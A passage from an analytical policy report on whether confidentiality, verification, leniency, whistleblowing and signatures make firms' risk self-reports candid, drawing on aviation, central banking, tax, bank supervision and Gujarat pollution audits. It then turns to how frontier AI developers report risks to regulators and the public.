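In this example, confidentiality has a larger effect than immunity only because publicity hurts the insurer more than the supervisor's action does. If the supervisor's action hurt more, immunity would have the larger effect. In either case, an insurer that is sure nobody will find the flaw admits it only when the report has both protections.

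Evidence from aviation suggests that fear of punishment greatly affects reporting. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet in Amsterdam abandoned its takeoff when the pilots saw another plane being towed across the runway. Dutch prosecutors took three controllers to court, which found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, told the aviation news site Flightglobal that incident reporting then fell by 50%, Moxon reports. The drop was about as large as the Danish one after 1997, although no law had changed who could read the reports. The comparison is rough, because a trial also brings publicity.

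The Global Aviation Information Network says that people who report incidents to New Zealand's aviation authority can ask it to remove their names, but rarely do. The authority still believes that many people hesitate to report, and blames a law that treats careless mistakes as offenses. Anonymity seems not to have been people's main concern, though those who badly wanted it may have chosen not to report at all, and so never asked for it.

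In *Drawing the Line*, Hudson gives two reasons besides fear of prosecution why people stay silent. They may think a report will make them look unprofessional, or that those in authority don't want to hear it. Immunity would not remove either concern. Confidentiality could ease the first, but only if it also keeps colleagues from finding out.

The Danish law also made it risky not to report. A pilot and a controller often witness the same close call, and each has to report it. If the pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller keeps immunity only by reporting it too. A controller who says nothing therefore risks both a fine for not reporting and punishment for the mistake. The law thus met a condition that the candor argument usually leaves out, that hiding a problem must have worse consequences than admitting it.

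### From a controller to a company

The Danish results transfer poorly to corporate risk reports, partly because the Danish system also protects employees from their own employer. At Naviair, reports go into a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open. The investigators give management an employee's name only in cases of lost competence, gross negligence or substance abuse. An analyst who writes a blunt paragraph in an ORSA has to defend it to colleagues and managers long before the insurance supervisor reads it, and keeping the report confidential from outsiders doesn't make that easier.

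Immunity is also harder to give a company. Air traffic authorities can often fix the cause of a close call without hurting the person who reported it. Danish reports showed, for instance, that private pilots were entering runways without permission mainly at one airport with a complicated layout. But when an insurer reports that it has too little capital, the remedy is to make it hold more, which is what it fears. A supervisor who promised not to require more capital would learn about the problem but leave policyholders exposed to it.

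Even under Denmark's immunity, an employer may still retrain a controller or take away a certificate, as long as it does so for safety and not as punishment. A supervisor could similarly agree not to fine a firm for a weakness it reports, while still requiring the firm to fix it. This would help much more with problems that are cheap to fix but embarrassing to admit than with a shortage of capital, which is expensive to fix.

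### Central bankers who learned they were on the record

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, has 19 members: seven governors in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional reserve banks. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members assumed that new ones would be published too.

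Alan Greenspan, the committee's chairman, had made an argument against publication much like the candor argument. He told Congress that committee members could not test half-formed ideas if the public would soon hear of them, and that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) tested whether he was right. Members seldom voted against Greenspan, so the study used a record of what they said about his proposals between 1989 and 1997. Members became less likely to voice disagreement once they knew the transcripts would be public. In a summary for the economics site VoxEU, Meade and Stasavage add that prepared statements replaced offhand remarks and interruptions.

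In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2017), Hansen, McMahon and Prat used software to analyze the same years of transcripts. They measured how speech changed for each of the 19 people who were members in October 1993. Every meeting had a discussion of the economy, for which members prepared in advance, and a discussion of policy, in which they responded to Greenspan's proposal.

| Average change per member after 1993 | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
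|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% (weak evidence) | +30% |
| Separate statements | No clear change | −16% |
| Questions | No clear change | −29% |
| Numbers quoted | +53% | +45% |

Members made fewer and longer contributions to the policy discussion, with more figures and fewer questions. Publication may not have caused all of this. The Federal Reserve began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which could have removed some short interjections. The economy and economists' ideas about monetary policy also changed. The Clinton administration appointed governors with more academic backgrounds, although the study limited the effect of these appointments by following only existing members.

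To separate the effect of publication from changes that affected everyone, Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with more experienced ones. Newcomers have more of their reputation still to make, so publication should affect them more. The researchers estimated how much more a newcomer's speech changed than a colleague's with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve. Relative to experienced colleagues, newcomers came to quote more numbers and raise a wider range of topics when discussing the economy. When discussing policy, they came to ask fewer questions, keep to a narrower range of topics and show less sign of dissent. Hansen and colleagues conclude that publication made newcomers both better prepared and more conformist.

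The evidence of conformity is rather weak. The measure of dissent, which software estimated from the topics a member raised, shifted by only 3.5% and showed no clear average change across all members. The same comparison using Meade and Stasavage's record of dissent pointed in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

Hansen and colleagues also tried to weigh the benefit of preparation against the harm from conformity. They measured a member's influence by whether colleagues later discussed the topics that member had raised. Newcomers' influence, including their influence on Greenspan, rose relative to that of experienced members, which suggests that the benefit was at least as large as the harm. But colleagues may take up a newcomer's topics for other reasons, such as because the topics are safe.

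Some disagreement may have moved outside the meeting, where Calomiris (2020) argues that members settle embarrassing disagreements. From 1957 to 2013, governors cast 208 dissenting votes and regional presidents cast 241, but only four of the governors' dissents came after 1993. Governors' dissents fell from about 5.5 a year to one every five years, while presidents' fell from about 4.6 a year to 3.6. Publication can't fully explain this difference, because the same transcripts covered both groups. One likely reason is that governors worked in the same buildings as the chairman. A former governor recalled that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning.

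Publication can't make a corporate risk report much less spontaneous, because staff draft it over weeks and lawyers may remove careless phrases whether or not the public will read it. The effect on preparation could apply better to these reports, because an author who expects outside readers has more reason to check the figures. The committee's debates are more like the board discussion behind a report than the report itself. A director who expects the supervisor to read the record of that discussion might prepare more carefully but save real objections for a private call. Keeping the record from the public would not change that, because the supervisor would still read it.

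### A tax form that only the tax authority reads

A company may claim a tax deduction without being sure that the tax authority will accept it. Accountants call this an uncertain tax position. Since 2007, American accounting rules have required companies to publish the total amount they hold in reserve in case such claims fail. Because the total combines claims from many countries, no single tax authority can learn much from it.

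In 2010 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) introduced a confidential form called Schedule UTP. A company with at least $100 million in assets has to describe each doubtful claim on its federal taxes for which it holds a reserve, though it doesn't have to give the amount. (It must also list claims it holds no reserve for because it expects to fight them in court, but these are rare.) The IRS extended the form to smaller companies in 2012 and 2014.

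The form gave companies a reason to change their public accounts. A company has to tell the IRS about a doubtful deduction if it holds a reserve against it, but usually doesn't have to if it can persuade its auditor that no reserve is necessary.

Towery (2017), in *Unintended Consequences of Linking Tax Return Disclosures to Financial Reporting*, matched confidential tax returns with public accounts to see whether companies had stopped making doubtful claims or had only stopped reserving for them. After the form was introduced, companies reported lower reserves but did not claim fewer tax benefits. The fall in reserves was concentrated among multinationals and companies that had held large reserves before.

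Conference slides by Rupert, Towery and Duxbury (2014), *Tax Uncertainty and Corporation Compliance*, describe an earlier version of the work, which used 5,121 annual observations of companies from 2007 to 2011. Towery compared companies that had to file the form with smaller ones that did not yet have to, before and after 2010. Additions to reserves fell at the companies that had to file, relative to the others. Those companies also paid less federal tax relative to the others, when they should have paid more if they had given up doubtful deductions.

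The comparison is weak in places because large companies differ from small ones in many ways and both were coming out of a recession. A Treasury official who discussed the paper suggested comparing companies just above and just below the $100 million threshold, which would be more alike. He also asked whether lower reserves might have mechanically changed the reported income against which the study measured taxes. Towery reported that the results held when she kept pretax income constant. Another study, *Does Schedule UTP Have Uniform Long-Run Effects on Corporate Tax Planning?*, examined 2008 to 2013 and also found that companies reported fewer uncertain benefits while the rate of tax they paid in cash did not change.

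Towery found that reserves fell most at companies that the IRS audits continually, although the evidence for this difference is weaker. An examiner is almost certain to follow up on what those companies report on the form. This fits the objection that a reader's powers can discourage candor even when nobody else will see the report.

The number of forms filed is weaker evidence. For 2010, 1,856 of the 12,044 corporations above the threshold (15.4%) filed one. The rest include both companies with nothing to report and companies that should have filed but didn't.

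Manlove (2025) interprets the lower reserves more favorably in *The Effect of Increased Private Tax Disclosure on the Relevance of Reserves*. Before the form was introduced, companies tended to reserve too much and paid only 24% to 48% of their reserves to tax authorities in settlements. Afterward, that share rose by 21% to 28% of its average. Companies may have documented their claims better because they expected more scrutiny, leaving less uncertainty to reserve for. If so, the confidential form made the public accounts more accurate.

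Manlove and Towery could both be right, since a company can trim an excessive reserve partly to avoid filling in a form. But settlements are an imperfect test of honesty. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company holds reserves of $100 million and eventually pays $40 million in settlements, or 40%. The share rises to 57% if the company removes $30 million that it never needed, but also if it removes $30 million of reserves against bad deductions that the IRS then fails to notice. Accounting rules require companies to assume that the tax authority knows everything, so in the second case the company has broken the rules, yet its reserves look just as accurate.

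This case applies better than the others to an ORSA or an ICAAP. The writer is a company, outside professionals check what it writes, and an admission can cost it money. The company also decides for itself whether it has anything to report, much as an insurer judges whether its risks depart significantly from the capital formula. The main difference is that the IRS and the company are competing for the same money, whereas a supervisor and an insurer both want the insurer to survive, so an insurer may have more to gain from being open.

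The case is evidence against the claim that keeping a report confidential is enough to make a company candid. It also shows that a private report can affect a public one, as in the earlier model of a speaker with two audiences, because companies appear to have changed what they told investors in order to tell the IRS less. It does not show that companies would have told the IRS more in public. No one compared the confidential form with a public one, and a public form might have made companies even more guarded.

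### When regulators had to publish their orders

The remaining case concerns the supervisors. In 1989, after a wave of failures among American savings institutions, Congress passed a law that required regulators to publish their enforcement orders against banks. Such orders had generally been secret until then, according to Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny*.

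*Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) compares the orders from before and after the law. Afterward, regulators issued more orders, intervened sooner and relied more on publicly visible signs of trouble. This fits Mehran and Spatt's complaint that examiners put off unpleasant decisions when outsiders can't tell. But the orders became longer and more complex, and contained more boilerplate.

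The 1989 law made other changes to bank regulation, and the failures that prompted it would probably have made regulators stricter anyway. Kleymenova and Tomy partly address this by comparing counties. Regulators intervened sooner and more often where more people read newspapers, which suggests that publicity had some effect of its own. But those counties may also differ in other ways, such as the kinds of banks they have.

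The increase in boilerplate is the most direct evidence in these cases that publication makes official writing less informative. But publication may not have made regulators vaguer about a given bank. If they issued more orders, and issued them earlier, more of the orders probably concerned routine problems, for which stock wording may be adequate.

Publication also seems to have hurt the banks. According to Chicago Booth's summary of a 2020 draft of the study, banks that received an order after the law were 36% to 45% more likely to fail than those that received one before. They also failed nearly nine months sooner, as depositors withdrew their money. This is a harder test of the fear of runs than the leaks that Mehran and Spatt cite, because the public learns from an order that regulators have found serious problems at a named bank. Some of those banks may have been beyond saving, in which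 case failing earlier could have limited the losses. In the draft, banks with published orders also improved their capital ratios slightly compared with banks without orders.

The study is better evidence about the supervisors who read a company's risk report than about the company that writes it. A company has a stronger reason to be vague in a published report than a regulator has in a published order, because the company is exposing its own weaknesses. The increase in boilerplate could therefore be greater in company reports. But if publishing orders makes supervisors act sooner, a company also has more to fear from what it tells them in confidence.

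## What has made self-reports more truthful?

Verification means checking a self-report against evidence that the firm does not control. In India, the United States and Italy it has made reports more accurate without any change in who read them. Regulators have also tried lighter penalties for firms that confess, tips from employees and a named executive's signature, with less evidence of success. Each of these tries to tip the same comparison. A firm that considers only its own interest will admit a weakness when

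cost of admitting it < chance that someone discovers it × loss if they do

In the earlier reinsurance example, an insurer with a 0.10 chance of discovery hides its flaw even in a confidential report. A supervisor could get the insurer to admit the flaw by raising the chance of discovery above 0.15, raising the loss if the flaw is discovered from 20 to more than 30, or cutting the loss from admitting it from 3 to less than 2. If the chance of discovery were 0.01, the loss on discovery would have to exceed 300.

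### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment with factories. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures what the plant releases into the air and water, and reports to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Because the plant chooses and pays the auditor, the audit is closer to a self-report than its name suggests. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what would happen if plants no longer hired their own auditors.

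Under the existing rules, the board could strike off an auditor for false reports and close a plant that submitted none. In practice, it gave the audits only a cursory review because it believed they were inaccurate. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but an honest one cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

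The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 233 randomly chosen plants followed new rules and the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the audit. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
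- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants under the old rules. The researchers did not warn auditors or give the results to the regulator, so they could see how auditors behaved when expecting no check.

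Under the old rules, auditors seem to have invented many of their numbers. They reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, with 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. Back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. If plants had been adjusting their equipment to stay just under the limit, the back-checks would have found them in that range too. Reporting a plant as just under the limit may also attract less attention than reporting it as well under.

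The next table covers eight pollutants. The percentages are approximate because they come from the study's statistical estimates.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Back-check readings within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still shaded some results. They put 39% of their smoke readings in the narrow band, compared with 14% of the back-check readings.

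The audit reports became more truthful without a change in who read them, since the regulator received them under both sets of rules. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from more honest auditors.

Plants also polluted less under the new rules. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups, including plants that had submitted no report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules than under the old ones, mostly because of cleaner water. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the reductions came mainly from plants far above them. Those plants risked the most from an honest report, because the board punished extreme violations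 more often. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's power more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for readings up to one and a half times the limit. The average reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

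### Why the new rules worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depended on each other, because a plant could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still win an auditor business without random assignment. Their data suggest that pay for accuracy had an effect of its own. The pollution that auditors reported under the new rules had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when this pay began.

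The package changed all three terms of the auditor's comparison: back-checks raised the chance of discovery, the better fee gave the auditor more to lose by being struck off, and the auditor no longer lost a client by reporting honestly. An honest report was still as damaging to the plant as before, but the plant no longer controlled the person who wrote it.

This last change is hard to copy in an insurer or a bank, where employees write the risk self-assessment and managers approve it. A supervisor could more easily copy the back-checks, though they may deter an insurer less than they deterred the auditors. If each visit has an independent one-in-five chance of a back-check, an auditor who invents readings on ten visits has an 89% chance of being checked at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An insurer that files one ORSA a year would face only a 20% chance each year.

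Even so, a 20% chance of detection might be enough if the report is confidential. In the reinsurance example, the insurer would be candid with its supervisor if that chance were above 15%, but with the public only if it were above 65%. If every check would find the flaw, checking one report in five would therefore make the confidential report candid but not the public one. Confidentiality helps a supervisor with few inspectors because fewer checks are needed to make reports candid.

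The Gujarat reform was also cheap, costing about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively put its benefits at $7,300. It helped that a second team could measure the same smoke. An insurer's judgment that its board understands its risks can't be checked by measuring again, and nobody can compare a stress test's estimate with the actual outcome unless the disaster happens.

### Examiners and loan losses

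Supervisors can, however, inspect a bank's loans on site. American banks file quarterly accounts known as call reports, which supervisors and private analysts use. A bank that expects some borrowers to default should make a provision for the loss, which counts as an expense. If it provides too little, it appears more profitable and better capitalized than it is. Examiners visit every 12 to 18 months and can make the bank increase the provision.

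*Loss Underreporting and the Auditing Role of Bank Exams* (Gunther and Moore, 2002) compared banks' originally filed year-end reports from 1996 to 1998, 25,514 in all, with the same reports as they stood in May 2000.

| Bank's situation in the year after the report | Share that later raised the reported provision |
|---|---|
| No examination | 0.7% |
| Examined in the first quarter | 2.7% |
| Examined and downgraded in the first quarter | 13.5% |

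Examiners visit troubled banks more often, and those banks might have corrected their accounts anyway, so Gunther and Moore used the dates when examinations were due to isolate the effect. Rules limit how long a bank may go without an examination, and there is no obvious reason why being due for one would otherwise make a bank more likely to revise old accounts. They estimated that an examination in the first half of the year raised the chance of an upward revision to the provision by 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the year. That effect is large relative to the 1.3% of all reports that had such a revision.

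The corrections were also large. Among banks that raised their provisions after an examination in the first half of the year, the average increase was more than 0.6% of assets, when a typical bank earned about 1.2% of its assets a year. Examinations led to corrections even at highly rated banks, which supervisors monitor mainly through the banks' own filings.

The corrections in the table are still rare. The true effect of examinations was probably greater, because the economy was healthy in those years and banks could put an examiner's findings into their next report instead of revising the last one. Gunther and Moore could not tell what had prompted any particular revision, or whether the bank had known about the loss. A related article, *Financial statements and reality*, concludes only that banks with emerging difficulties often significantly underreport them, "intentionally or not".

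### Surprise inspections in Italy

In Italy, chance played a larger part in which banks were inspected. *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2020) studied small local lenders called mutual banks. Every year their supervisor, the Bank of Italy, draws up a list of weaker banks that are eligible for inspection. It had enough staff to inspect an average of 77 of the roughly 143 banks on the list, and it chose the order using a confidential computer ranking. The study found no sign that the inspected banks were in worse condition than the eligible banks that were not inspected, so the uninspected banks show roughly what would have happened without an inspection.

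A team of about five arrives at the bank without warning. It can read loan applications, collateral records and the bank's correspondence with a borrower, none of which the bank has to include in its regular reports. It can also order the bank to reclassify a loan as bad.

After an inspection, the amount of loans that banks classified as bad rose by about 3.6%, and their provisions rose by 3.8%. Both increases came within a quarter, which suggests that the inspection caused them. The banks were already reporting on their lending to the Bank of Italy every month, so reporting to the supervisor had not been enough to make them disclose these losses. Publicity may have been one reason they held back, since a larger provision also lowers the profit that a bank reports to investors.

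Other research supports these findings. *The disciplining effect of bank supervision* (Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, 2025) found that when software used by Brazil's central bank led to supervisory action, banks revealed inconsistencies in the credit risk they had reported. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) found that stricter supervision during the global financial crisis made troubled American banks recognize more of their losses. Stricter supervision also made supervisors more likely to close these banks, and to close them sooner, so the banks had good reason not to volunteer the losses.

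When an examiner orders a bank to restate a loss, the bank's report becomes more accurate, but the bank doesn't necessarily become more candid. Candor would show in what the bank writes before anyone checks. The bank studies mostly measure corrections, while the Gujarat experiment came closer to measuring candor, because auditors wrote down their readings without knowing which ones the colleges would repeat. After the Italian inspections, though, directors became more likely to leave and banks hired more staff to monitor and control their own business. These changes might last, and could make later reports more truthful.

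A supervisor short of inspectors can also require a bank's outside auditor to report to it. Balakrishnan, De George and colleagues (2020) found that such rules made banks less risky, but also lowered their profits, slowed their loan growth and raised their audit fees. Lower risk is only indirect evidence of truthfulness, because a bank can become safer without becoming more open.

### Firms that report their own violations

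Some regulators offer lighter penalties to companies that find, report and fix their own violations, an arrangement known as self-policing. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency has run such a program since the 1990s. Self-policing reduces the consequences of admitting a problem, much as immunity did for Danish pilots, but usually doesn't eliminate them.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves. Plants were more likely to keep their promises when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and when they had made those promises without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to keep them. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based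 enforcement".

Surveillance helped while explicit threats did not, possibly because a plant that promises to police itself to escape a penalty gets what it wants as soon as it promises, whereas surveillance continues afterwards. The study measures whether plants followed through and obeyed the law, which is not quite the same as whether they reported truthfully. An earlier paper by Short and Toffel, from 2008, bears more directly on truthfulness. They found that plants were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, which made discovery more likely, and if they would have immunity from prosecution for what they reported.

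The finding about plants with poor records matters for insurers and banks because supervisors most need candor from the weakest firms, and a promise of leniency seems least likely to make those firms candid.

### Employees who inform

An employee can reveal things that an inspector would struggle to find. In the earlier case of the motor insurer, a senior manager struck out the result of a storm test. The finished report contains no trace of the test, but everyone on the risk team knows about it. If any of them might tell the supervisor, the manager is much more likely to be caught. Whistleblowing doesn't help with the insurer that never ran the test, because nobody there has anything to reveal.

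In a 2017 study, the accounting researcher Jaron Wilde found that American companies whose employees had made whistleblowing allegations to the government became less likely to misreport their finances, and less aggressive in avoiding tax, than similar companies without allegations. The effect lasted at least two years. Fear of further informants may explain only part of it. Accused companies also expect more attention from auditors and regulators, and some may have been at their worst when the employee spoke up and would have improved anyway.

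Tips also help a supervisor decide where to send its inspectors. According to Passalacqua and colleagues, the Bank of Italy adds about seven mutual banks a year to its inspection plan by hand, sometimes because of information from whistleblowers. Suppose ten of 100 banks are hiding losses and the supervisor can inspect 20. If it chooses at random, it will find two of the ten on average. If employees at five banks send in tips, three of which are right, and the supervisor inspects those five banks and 15 others at random, it will find about four on average.

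A firm that fears informants could respond by telling fewer employees about its risks or putting less in writing. It would then be harder to catch, and probably worse at assessing its risks.

### An executive's signature

When a supervisor fines a company for a misleading report, the shareholders pay. The executive who approved the report may lose nothing, and may even have earned a bonus before the fine. Requiring that executive to sign the report personally is meant to make them share the loss if someone discovers the concealment.

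The signature on an American ORSA does this only weakly. In the attestation described earlier, from the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 4*, the chief risk officer vouches for the process and confirms that the board was given a copy, but does not vouch for the assessment of the risks. The officer at the insurer that deleted its storm test could therefore sign honestly. Officers also attest only to the best of their knowledge, which protects those who avoid asking awkward questions.

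In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that, as far as they know, its financial report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission. An executive who knowingly signs a false certificate can go to prison.

In the summer of 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the first certifications from more than 900 large companies. Researchers disagree about whether these certifications mattered. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found that share prices did not react. Beverly Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied only the 42 bank holding companies in the group and found that their shares rose when the executives signed. Investors may have learned more from the banks' certificates because a bank's loans are hard for outsiders to judge.

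These studies measured whether investors valued the signatures, not whether the accounts became more accurate. Any improvement in later years would be hard to attribute to the signatures, because the same law created a new body to oversee auditors. Signatures therefore have the weakest evidence of all these measures. In principle, they should work best when combined with inspections, since an executive has little reason to fear signing a false statement that nobody will check.

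### Gaming the check

A firm that knows what the supervisor will check can improve only that. In Gujarat, the pay formula compared auditors' readings of nine pollutants with the back-checks. The audit reports also described the plant and recommended improvements, but an auditor could not earn more by writing those parts carefully. The formula also averaged the errors, so an auditor could overstate one pollutant, understate another and still appear accurate. German insurers sometimes treat departures from the capital formula similarly.

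Firms can also prepare for a check if they know its date. Passalacqua and colleagues cite research on stress tests whose dates banks knew well in advance. The banks moved into safer investments before the tests and moved back afterward, so the supervisor received accurate figures about a portfolio that the banks did not normally hold. Gujarat's plants also knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls that day. The unannounced back-checks made this less useful.

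These problems are worse for a written risk self-assessment, because a supervisor can check only some of it. If a supervisor starts comparing the solvency ratios in ORSAs with insurers' accounting records, the ratios will probably become more accurate, but insurers may then choose optimistic stress scenarios instead, which are harder to prove wrong. The supervisor can make this shift harder by varying what it checks and not announcing its choice in advance.

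### When punishment leads to silence

A firm can often avoid both lying and confessing by reporting nothing. In the reinsurance example, suppose the insurer can also file late, or argue that the rules do not apply to it, at a cost of 2.5. The table gives the expected cost of each choice in a confidential report:

| Chance of discovery | Hide the flaw | Admit it | Don't report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
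| 0.50 | 10 | 3 | 2.5 |

Better checking stops the insurer from lying, but the insurer then chooses not to report. The supervisor gets an honest report only if the insurer loses more than 3 by not reporting. Treating insurers that admit flaws more harshly would make matters worse, because they would lose more by admitting flaws but no more than before by not reporting.

Something like this seems to have happened in Gujarat. In each year of the experiment, between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group submitted no audit. Some had closed or were disputing whether the rules covered them, and others took the risk. Duflo and colleagues infer that, under the old rules, especially dirty plants tended not to submit audits, which they attribute to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for the worst readings. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from comparing the reform's effect on all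 plants with its smaller effect on those that submitted audits.

The new rules made plants neither less nor more likely to submit an audit. Under the new rules, 70% of plants submitted one each year, while under the old rules the share fell from 74% to 64%. Neither year's difference was statistically significant. The other 30% of plants under the new rules submitted nothing, even though the law allowed the regulator to close them for it.

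## What do frontier AI developers report, to whom, and how frankly?

AI developers now report on their risks to officials, outside evaluators and the public, often in different versions. Outsiders cannot see the confidential versions that governments receive, so they cannot compare them with what the same companies publish. Evidence about developers' candor comes from their public documents and from a few reports that an evaluator read in both full and redacted form.

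### The reporting channels

The EU's reporting channel is the closest to an insurer's ORSA. The AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, meaning severe, large-scale risks from the most capable models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that a developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the act's Code of Practice. The developer must then give the EU AI Office a framework, which is its policy for identifying and limiting these risks.

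The code also commits the developer to send the AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market. The developer has to explain why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The second requirement loosely resembles a reverse stress test. The AI Office gets these documents essentially in full. The developer publishes summaries only where they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards.

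California relies more on publication. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish their frameworks and issue a report with each new model. They may redact trade secrets and details whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

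California's SB 53 requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The developer must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law. They can cover models that a company uses internally long before the public hears of them. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

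The wording leaves some room for a developer that prefers not to assess its risks, since it has to summarize "any assessment", much as an American insurer has to report the risks it has identified. The framework limits this freedom, because the developer must describe in it how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use, and then do what it described. But an official who receives only a summary may need to ask for more detail, as American insurance regulators often do.

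New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now largely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and its main duties start on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California generally allows 15 days. The act also creates an AI office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises insurers and banks and so has experience with firms' accounts of their own risks.

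Maheshwari and colleagues designed one format for internal-use reports that would suit the EU, California and New York. They intend its indicators of insider threats mainly for regulators, not for the public summary. A detailed account of how a disloyal employee could misuse a model might help one do so, which is a good reason to keep this part confidential even if confidentiality has no effect on candor.

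An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration would not release information about the framework. Participating developers may know its terms, but the public cannot tell what they hand over or what officials do with it.

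| Channel | What officials receive | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Framework and a report on each model | Summaries, where necessary |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Framework and a report on each new model, with redactions |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Reports on internal use; incident reports | Framework and other safety information, with redactions |
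| US voluntary framework | Early access to models | Very little |

Officials with access to a model can test it themselves instead of trusting the developer's report. But they would still depend on the developer to tell them how it trained the model and what went wrong in the process.

### What an official reader can do

The June order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. The October 2026 Lawfare analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

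These actions show how much a developer can lose when a government reads its reports. If a developer earned $20 million a day from its best models (an invented figure), withdrawing them for 19 days, as Anthropic had to, would cost it $380 million, whereas California's largest fine for a single violation is $1 million.

The developer in this example has found a flaw and thinks that admitting it to the government has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a withdrawal, so the expected cost of admitting it is $38 million. If the fine were the only penalty for hiding the flaw, the developer would hide it even if it were certain to be caught. If being caught also led to a withdrawal of the same length, the expected cost of hiding the flaw would be $381 million times the chance of being caught, and the developer would do better to admit it once that chance exceeded about 10%.

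The withdrawal doesn't show that the government punished Anthropic for an admission. But other developers now know that officials who worry about a model can take it off the market within days, and confidentiality gives no protection against that. In Europe, the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and lets the European Commission have a model restricted or recalled.

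California's law penalizes materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. An optimistic developer is therefore fairly safe from penalties, as banks that took credit for planned improvements would have been under a similar rule.

### A training error at Google

Not long ago, developers sometimes published little or nothing about their models' safety. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a safety report, which an AI governance expert called "meager" and "worrisome", according to Kahn and Nolan's Fortune article *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* points out that during those weeks outsiders could not tell whether Google had done any safety testing. OpenAI published no safety report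 for GPT-4.1.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and has sections on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Google's disclosure of a mistake is better evidence of its candor than the report's length.

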